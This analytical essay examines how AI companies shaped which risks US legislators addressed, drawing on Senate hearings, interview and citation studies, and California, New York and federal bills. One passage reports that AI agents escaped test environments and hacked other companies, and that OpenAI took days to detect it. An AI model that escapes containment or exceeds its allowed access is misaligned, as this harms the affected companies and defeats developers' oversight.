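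The inevitability argument can also be read in more than one way. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Leach takes this as a sign that Blumenthal had ruled out slowing the technology or limiting the companies' power. But the comparison also supports stronger enforcement, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license advanced AI models.

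Leach worked alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have marked the same passages. Because the paper quotes representative statements without counting them, it is unclear how often senators disagreed with the three ideas. The paper also does not compare the hearing on journalism, where no technology company testified, with the other five. If senators talked about benefits and inevitability just as much at that hearing, they probably did not need executives in the room to prompt them.

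The paper is openly critical of AI from the start. It describes the models as machines that copy patterns without understanding, and calls much of the industry's language hype. A reader who expects AI to bring large benefits could conclude from the same transcripts that senators and executives agreed because both were right. Independent scientists were optimistic too. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had signed the letter calling for a pause, told the second hearing that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

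Russell and Bengio's testimony is hard to explain if companies control what senators hear about risk. Both had publicly warned of catastrophe, and Blumenthal invited them to testify alongside Amodei, who warned that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks. For the last hearing, Blumenthal invited William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board. A chair captured by the industry would be unlikely to choose such witnesses.

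Leach concludes that promises of future benefits obscured existing harms, such as discrimination and energy use. This resembles the crowding-out argument about extinction warnings, except that the distraction here is promised benefits. The paper shows that senators accepted the promises. But it doesn't count how much time each harm received, so it cannot show that discrimination would have received more time without the promises.

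### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Blumenthal opened the first of these hearings by naming the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality as risks before any witness spoke, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that Altman then told the senators that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical". He proposed licences and tests for AI models before release. He discussed risks including voter manipulation, lost jobs and, more vaguely, "significant harm to the world". According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Booker. Cheddar reports that Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI. The two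 companies on the panel gave different advice, and several senators preferred Altman's.

Legislators did not always adopt Altman's view of the risks. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence could cause human extinction. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of job losses, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

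When Altman returned in May 2025, Republicans controlled the Senate and his message had changed. Tech Brew (2025) contrasts his support for licensing in 2023 with his new view that government approval before release would be "disastrous". He used that word, but in reply to a leading question from Ted Cruz, the committee's chair. Cruz had asked how much America would harm its chances of winning the race if it copied the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process.

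Altman was less absolute at other moments. When Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", though he said he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He agreed with Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense. The other three witnesses said the country needed federal standards, while Altman said they could be helpful but were unnecessary. He also wanted a single, light federal framework instead of different rules in each state.

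Microsoft had moved in the same direction. In 2023 it had called for licences for the most capable models, but Smith now warned that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation.

The table shows which dangers each executive discussed in 2025. The first column of dangers includes Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025).

| Witness | Dangers in the opening statement | Dangers discussed in answers | Dangers not mentioned |
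|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Authoritarian AI prevailing; unspecified "new risk areas" | Harm to children, emotional reliance on AI, privacy, rapid job change, deepfakes, bias | Biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control |
| Smith, Microsoft | Machines that outperform people at their jobs | Deepfakes, bias, cyber attacks, power bills, water use, biological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
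| Su, AMD | Losing the American lead | Chinese competition, weak supply chains, insecure chips | Harm to children, discrimination, job loss, loss of control |
| Intrator, CoreWeave | Chinese competition | Power shortages, slow permits, conflicting state rules | Harm to children, discrimination, job loss, loss of control |

Although four executives testified and the hearing's title was about beating China, senators' questions brought up most of the dangers in the third column. The Republicans Bernie Moreno and Jerry Moran asked about children and privacy. Among the Democrats, Ed Markey asked about discrimination, Gary Peters about jobs, Ben Ray Luján about water and John Fetterman about power bills.

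By this hearing, senators and witnesses had almost stopped discussing catastrophic risks. Tim Sheehy joked about the Terminator films, and Fetterman asked about the "singularity", a point at which AI improves itself beyond human understanding. Smith mentioned biological and nuclear weapons only when Cruz asked about controls on chip exports. Altman could easily have brought up the extinction statement he had signed two years earlier, but he did not, which is some evidence against the view that OpenAI's strategy was to distract legislators with talk of extinction.

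Altman did volunteer one risk from his own product. After Moreno's question about children, he asked to add that people were increasingly relying on AI for emotional support and this needed careful watching. When Moran asked about data, Altman predicted that the privacy of what people tell AI systems would become one of the most important issues in AI.

Altman was less forthcoming about jobs. Peters said Altman had told him in a private meeting the year before that AI could limit "upwards of 70%" of jobs ("limit" may be a transcription error for "eliminate"). Altman did not dispute this and agreed that change could come fast. But his written testimony described AI agents as assistants to workers in every industry and did not mention possible job losses. This is only one senator's recollection, but it suggests that legislators can hear a more alarming account of a risk in private meetings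 than in public testimony.

The one-sided panel probably mattered most when witnesses answered senators' questions. Smith assured Fetterman that Microsoft would manage its data centres so that they did not raise the community's electricity prices, and Fetterman thanked him and moved on to Altman. An economist or a consumer advocate on the panel could have disputed this assurance.

### Who was following whom

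The hearing offers more evidence that Republican senators influenced AI companies than the reverse, though companies may also have persuaded those senators that regulation would make America lose the race with China. Cruz, the chair, spoke first. He said America had to beat China, attacked European regulation, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported a milder version of President Biden's approach. His position on this subject was to the right of the industry's. Altman then said that Cruz had inspired him to depart from his script, and later remarked that he did not want to live in Europe either.

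However, Altman's written testimony already contrasted "democratic AI" with an authoritarian version before he had heard Cruz's speech, since Senate rules generally require witnesses to submit it at least a day in advance. He would have known from the hearing's title what the chair wanted to discuss. Bachrach and Baratz warned about this kind of anticipated reaction, but here the company may have been anticipating the legislator rather than the reverse.

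*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, offers a similar guess, that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". His business had also changed by 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users and OpenAI was part of a $500 billion plan to build data centres, so a delay in approving a model would have cost much more than in 2023. Altman's own explanation was that he had learned more about how the world works. All of these explanations could be true, and the transcripts don't show which ones are. The two hearings were also before different committees, so some of the contrast may reflect their members' interests.

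The party in power cannot fully explain OpenAI's position in 2026. Republicans still controlled the Senate in September, when the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the same Commerce Committee. The mood in Congress may explain more. By then, senators of both parties were demanding information from the company about a breach of the AI start-up Hugging Face, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports.

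### Closed forums, briefings and letters

Some of the most important meetings between companies and Congress leave no transcript. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine "AI Insight Forums". The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates together with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer kept reporters out, hoping to make the discussion franker. Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected to the secrecy.

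Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone had raised a hand. This reveals little, because nobody had to say what the role should be. Later forums covered work, elections, privacy, copyright, catastrophic risk and national security, so the organisers did not limit the agenda to the executives' favourite subjects. But an outsider cannot tell how much time each risk received or who changed the senators' minds.

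The organiser's choice of guests matters even more at private briefings, where the minority has no right to call witnesses. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed bipartisan briefing on AI dangers for 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. None represented an AI company. Senators who attended would have heard a great deal about catastrophe because Sanders had picked speakers who worry about it.

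Legislators were also asking for public testimony. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the letter to Altman, they complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Company representatives did face questions from the New York City Council that autumn. According to *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (650 KENI, 2026), a brief radio-station report, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google struggled to give assurances about safety.

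Executives can write to Congress directly to raise subjects that a committee chair has not chosen. In late November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking Congress for federal rules on AI, including what Constantin calls a speed limit in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The essay's main subject was a risk that had hardly come up before the Commerce Committee in 2025. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that they thought both companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules.

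If that was Amodei's aim, the essay had little early success. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review, says his proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Warnings from people inside his company had caused much more alarm in September, when *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". Legislators may trust employees more than Amodei because employees have less to gain from a law that suits the company. But the employees also spoke only weeks after Congress had learned of the Hugging Face breach, when members already had reason to worry.

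## Interviews, surveys and text counts

To learn what companies tell legislators in private, researchers can interview people who work on AI policy. They can also look for indirect signs of influence in news reports, surveys of legislators, social media posts and companies' comments to regulators.

### What insiders describe

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to collect insiders' accounts in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

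The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | What the experts say companies do |
|---|---:|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promote some problems, standards and descriptions of AI over others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials in private, at social events and through trade associations |
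| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, supply computing power and promote scholars who agree with them |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold details about their models and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence journalists or what they publish |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Fund campaigns, or offer favours such as speaking engagements |

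The experts described several kinds of agenda-setting. Companies tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose the race with China, or that a country must choose between safety and innovation. They hold workshops to explain to officials which AI harms are important. An AI ethics researcher said that companies keep attention on generated text and images so that police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the armed forces about their own statistics.

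Companies can also offer their own practices as a starting point for law. A think-tank executive thought that voluntary rules such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had in effect set the agenda for regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend this argument to technical methods. Companies present encryption, bias controls, model evaluations and alignment techniques as answers to worries about privacy, fairness and safety. Yew and Judge argue that companies also gain legal influence from these methods, which can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit them. For example, a committee might spend its time on how developers should test their models and never discuss who pays when a model hurts somebody. Its members would still care about safety, but they would be working largely from the companies' definition of it. The methods may also make AI safer, and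 a company can benefit legally from a technique that it developed for good reasons.

One expert said elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. The same expert considered apparent industry consensus the most powerful channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. A trade association can create that appearance even when its members disagree. Two of the European experts said the largest companies have the most control over what an association says.

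Academic capture can happen without anyone changing their mind. Few universities can afford the computers needed to study large models, and researchers who borrow a company's computers may choose questions that are useful to the company. Companies can also put scholars who already agree with them on advisory boards or endow their professorships. Legislators then hear more from those scholars. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying in a similar way, as help that lets sympathetic legislators do more.

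The count of 15 out of 17 experts is limited evidence. The interviewer had raised agenda-setting with them, and Wei and colleagues define it broadly enough to include emphasising a particular point of view, which nearly every lobbyist does. The count also measures only how many experts believe a channel matters. Most of them had observed Congress from outside, and none represented the companies.

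Most of the experts, though, did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and one said that some companies might sincerely want to protect public health and safety. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, as Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would predict, and two of them doubted it. One said that developers had not yet turned AI into a successful business worth protecting, which is no longer true. The other, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

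Wei and colleagues add, citing press reports, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This casts some doubt on the sincerity of executives' warnings, but a company can want regulation and still object to a particular bill.

### What companies put in writing

In two of the experts' accounts, companies gain power from information. They know more than officials about their own models and can choose what to reveal, and they can overwhelm officials with technical material. Only one expert mentioned this last tactic, but *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has since examined it with much more data.

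Federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before they finalize it. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group. If businesses were trying to overwhelm regulators with evidence, their comments should have cited many sources.

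Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let an industry capture regulators through information.

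They also checked whether commenters cited their own work, since an industry might fill the record with its own research. More than half of the commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. These included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, so groups that criticise the industry may cite their own evidence as readily as the industry does.

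A citation count misses some of what companies know. An engineer's description of how a model behaves in use may have no footnotes and still be the most informative thing an agency receives. The business group also includes companies of every kind, so the averages could hide unusual behaviour by a few frontier developers. An agency has usually chosen its subject by the time it asks for comments, so companies that want a different subject on the agenda have to act earlier. A company that can get a private meeting with an official may also see little need to cite sources.

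### Counting allegations in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for the industry's influence in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and, drawing on earlier research, listed 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies might capture regulation.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
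| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in a company |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium or a monopoly |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms |

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that members of the research community had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms in 89 of the articles.

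They also found that 49 articles contained an argument that served to justify the companies' actions. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in the AI race, came next, followed by arguments about competitiveness, which appeared in 12.

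Coding news reports in this way counts allegations but does not measure influence. If Reuters reports that an executive met a minister, researchers can record a private meeting, but they can seldom tell from the article whether the minister's priorities changed. Birhane and colleagues partly concede this. They call their study descriptive and say it does not try to quantify how much capture occurs or what causes it. However, the counts are not enough to support their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

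The totals also depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the private forum and 3% of those from Reuters. The forum's share was higher because its members had gathered stories about capture. Reuters may also report a summit without mentioning the lobbying that preceded it.

Readers can also disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Two researchers labelled each of the 100 articles separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. In one case, only one of them labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. They discussed such differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on, including this one. The final list therefore reflects a consensus among people who share a critical view of the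 industry, and another team might reach a different one.

The label most relevant to salience is "government adopting industry framing", which the researchers used when officials repeated industry positions or considered no others. This label appeared most often alongside talk of competitiveness. But governments worried about competitiveness long before the AI industry existed, so an official who mentions it may not have got the idea from a company.

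### Whether Congress follows the public

Schiff used Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019 to test whether Congress responds to public attention to AI, as Culpepper's theory requires. The data include 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keywords to identify which tweets and articles discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries.

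The analysis compares weekly counts. Two series that both grow over three years will appear related even if they aren't. Schiff's first model adjusts for such trends, then tests whether Congress tweeted more than expected in the weeks when the public did. The table shows how congressional tweets changed when public tweets rose by one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary weekly swing.

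| Subject of the tweets | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra congressional tweets | Increase | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

Public attention predicted Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but its effect on attention to AI ethics was not statistically significant. Schiff had thought that the public might have a special role in raising ethical concerns, but found no support for this. However, the economic and ethical effects differ by 0.20 tweets a week, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives that difference a standard error of about 0.26. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so Congress may have responded to the public on ethics too.

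A same-week comparison also cannot show who moved first. The link from Congress to the public was just as reliable statistically (*p* = 0.002), although it amounted to only 2.4% of the public's much larger output. Schiff's second model gives better evidence of order because it uses tweets and articles from the previous two weeks to predict those in the current week. In that model, the public's tweets again predicted Congress's, but not the reverse.

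Neither model includes companies. If OpenAI or Google had announced something remarkable, the public might have tweeted about it at once and members of Congress a week later, and in the models this would have looked like the public influencing Congress. People who tweeted with #AI were also not very typical voters. About 19% of their tweets discussed innovation and 5% ethics, which suggests that many of them were enthusiasts or worked in technology.

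The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, overtaking innovation. Among the public, it rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Somebody other than the tweeting public was probably drawing Congress's attention to bias, rights and safety. Companies either could not prevent this or did not mind it, and some may have encouraged it by publishing their own ethical principles.

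### Whom legislators listen to

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators about whose advice on AI they valued, as a follow-up to Schiff and Schiff's email experiment. Of 7,355 legislators, 129 took part, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of those who replied and 54% of all state legislators. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the results are a rough guide at best.

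The legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them. The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, members of both parties ranked academics second on average. Although Republicans valued companies' advice more, 70% of them said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, as did 76% of Democrats, when the alternative was to say that the risks would be fairly easy to address.

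Jacobson and colleagues also studied how states passed some of the first AI laws, and found what they call "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an established area, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own experts, lobbyists and party disputes. AI fits into many of these areas, so campaigners can attach an AI bill to whichever one gives it the best chance of passing.

In 2019 Jeff Clayton, the director of the bail insurers' trade group, played a central part in drafting an Idaho bill to regulate algorithms that estimate whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Courts had begun to consider these algorithms, and bail insurers would lose business if courts released more people without bail. The bill's supporters first argued that the algorithms might be racially biased. When other legislators disputed this, the supporters emphasised that nobody could see how the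 algorithms worked. They removed the requirement to show that the algorithms were free of bias, kept the requirement for public access to data, and won unanimous support.

This is one of the clearest examples of businesses influencing which AI risk legislators addressed. The bail insurers did not make AI, and they wanted legislators to worry about it. Secrecy replaced discrimination as the problem to address because a law against secrecy was easier to pass, and the insurers found either acceptable.

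Colorado passed two AI laws in successive years, with very different patterns of support and opposition. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition in schools and policing. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Several Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

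Jacobson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the academics, partly to the AI developers' isolation, and partly to the decision to combine schools with policing, which kept the debate from becoming another argument about crime. The second bill also restricted government instead of private business, which may have appealed to Republicans regardless of who testified. Because the researchers studied only bills that became law, they could not observe any that companies had quietly stopped. They warn that developers have since become better organised.

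The parties have moved apart since then. In 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, built a database of what members of Congress had said or proposed about AI. Mathur classed nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the other side's view. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, slightly less than half of Congress, so AI may still not have been very salient to many of the rest.

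A member's classification does not show how close they are to the industry. Sponsoring a bill for more safeguards was enough to classify a member as "critical", so a senator who agreed with Anthropic's requests for regulation could be classified that way. A "positive" member might want quicker permits for power plants and have no opinion on chatbots.

Mathur, who calls the method subjective, emailed every member to check the result. Worried staff persuaded Mathur to move about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Representative Dave Min had warned at a roundtable that the effects of AI could lead to a revolution, but his reply to NOTUS praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI.

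Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that AI money in the election was affecting members of Congress, which could explain why the Democrats were nervous. They may also have worried about China, or held mixed views that a one-word label misrepresented. If fear of donors was the reason, this was another case of anticipated reaction, but the emails do not show whose reaction the members had in mind.

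### Where the methods agree

In both the interviews and the news reports, companies mostly say that regulation will hurt innovation or help China, and Leach found similar themes in the Senate hearings. Neither Wei and colleagues' examples of agenda-setting nor the 11 arguments that Birhane and colleagues identified includes a warning about extinction, even though some of the news articles came from the weeks around Britain's summit on AI safety. This counts somewhat against the theory that the industry mainly distracts legislators with talk of catastrophe. But the news researchers were looking for arguments that excuse companies from regulation, so they might have missed a warning that a company used to promote rules it liked.

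Both surveys of politicians suggest that Republicans are more receptive to these arguments than Democrats. Companies may not have caused this difference. In the state survey, conducted a year before ChatGPT's release and the lobbying boom that followed, Republicans were already somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that regulating AI would stifle innovation (*p* = 0.09).

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers used overlapping sources. Birhane and colleagues consulted the earlier interview study when they reviewed the research behind their list, and the experts in those interviews presumably read much the same news as everyone else in AI policy. The citation counts from comments to regulators are more independent, since they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the industry. They fit the experts' view that companies rely more on meetings, reputation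 and apparent consensus than on published evidence. If that view is right, a rival group could send legislators better research than the companies do and still get less attention.

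## Comparing what firms asked for with what bills say

When a company sends legislators a letter or its own draft bill, a researcher can compare it with each version of the actual bill. The comparison can show which risks the drafters added, removed or redefined, without relying on anyone's memory of a private meeting.

A change to a bill that matches a company's request only suggests that the company influenced it. Other groups may have asked for the same thing, the sponsor may have needed the change to win votes, or the company and the sponsor may both have copied an earlier law. The evidence is stronger if the request came first and nobody else made it, and strongest if the legislator says where the change came from.

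### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against "critical harms" such as biological attacks. Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill if he amended it. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes part of the letter. Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning state action against poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. It wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

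In August Wiener removed most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. He also dropped a planned agency that Anthropic had opposed, and said publicly that he had accepted several of the company's proposals, though not all. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the request was specific and came before the amendments, and the legislator named the company. But the amendments mainly changed how the state could respond to a risk, and left the list of critical harms much the same.

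Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it applied only to the most expensive models, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

### How many casualties make a catastrophe

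A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California bill by Wiener on safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The thresholds in these laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, though people often describe them as 50-death or 100-death thresholds.

| Law or proposal | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Companies' stated positions |
|---|---|---:|---|
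| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million | Anthropic cautiously favourable after amendments; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI preferred federal rules |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it (2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised it; Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support once the governor signed an agreed version |
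| Anthropic's draft federal bill (October 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Anthropic wrote it |

In June 2025 Clark complained that the RAISE Act defined a safety incident too broadly, gave companies only 72 hours to report one, and could impose multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations. In negotiations, Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and replaced much of the text with California's wording, but they kept the 72-hour deadline. Clark got part of what he wanted, though other companies had also objected to the bill.

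The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses almost the same definition of catastrophe as California's SB 53. Its July text covers "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) had published a policy framework recommending a definition in line with SB 53. Both documents drew on the California law, so their similarity doesn't show that Congress copied Anthropic.

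Companies may have had more influence at the earlier stage. Before SB 53 passed, legislators tried to satisfy its opponents by dropping mandatory independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

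This supports what the think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues, that voluntary company policies had in effect set the agenda for regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Legislators may also have chosen these practices because no others had been tried.

### Five harms and one definition

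Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a harm is a catastrophe only if it is large enough, arises from a single incident and has one of the listed causes. The model must have helped someone develop or release a weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The table applies these tests to five invented cases.

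| Invented harm | Large enough in one incident? | Listed cause? | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists secret information about making a pathogen, which kills 300 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model acting alone attacks a hospital network; 9 patients die, 30 suffer serious injuries and the damage is $600 million | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot encourages 60 teenagers to kill themselves in separate conversations, and all of them die | Probably not, since these look like 60 incidents | Probably not | No |
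| Biased hiring software rejects 200,000 qualified applicants | No, since lost wages are probably not property damage | No | No |
| Companies replace 500,000 office workers with AI | No | No | No |

The hospital attack involves 39 deaths and serious injuries, so 12 more would make it a catastrophe. SB 1047 might have covered it even with 39, because it had a lower threshold of $500 million. If a criminal had directed the attack with a model's help, SB 53 would probably not cover it however many people died, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The FRONTIER Act covers more of these cases because it also includes help with a "cyber weapon".

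The definition leaves out most of the harms that voters are likely to encounter. This omission is defensible because testing a model for knowledge of pathogens does little to prevent biased hiring, and a developer needs to know which risks its safety plan must address. California also passed a law on companion chatbots in the same year as SB 53, so legislators evidently had time for both.

The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable risk. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that persuaded an assessor that its model would help cure cancer might therefore be allowed to take more risk. Leach found that senators accepted such promises in the oversight hearings, and this definition would give those promises legal weight.

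### Preemption and the "patchwork"

Leaving a harm out of a federal law matters more if the same law stops states from dealing with it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to relieve developers of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation, and had warned about Chinese competition. Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium in the *New York Times*, calling it too blunt.

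State officials of both parties also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Several supporters, including Cruz, voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, so fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. Still, many of the largest AI companies wanted preemption and lost, partly because of concern about children.

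President Trump's order of December 2025 tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration disliked. In the order, he complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and described a race with America's adversaries. The two arguments reinforce each other, since complying with fifty sets of rules would slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

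The companies used both arguments but did not invent them. Businesses had complained for years about a patchwork of state privacy laws. Outside the companies, Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a statute with a three-year "national learning period" to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ball's draft is a possible source for the three-year length, though three years is also an obvious compromise for anyone who thinks ten is too long.

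Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the discussion draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its focus on catastrophe but told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that state laws did far more for children and consumers.

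Congress was also negotiating a deal that month in which supporters of preemption would accept online safety legislation in exchange for preemption, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such a deal could leave children's safety highly salient in Congress while state protections against other AI risks, such as discrimination, were lost with much less notice.

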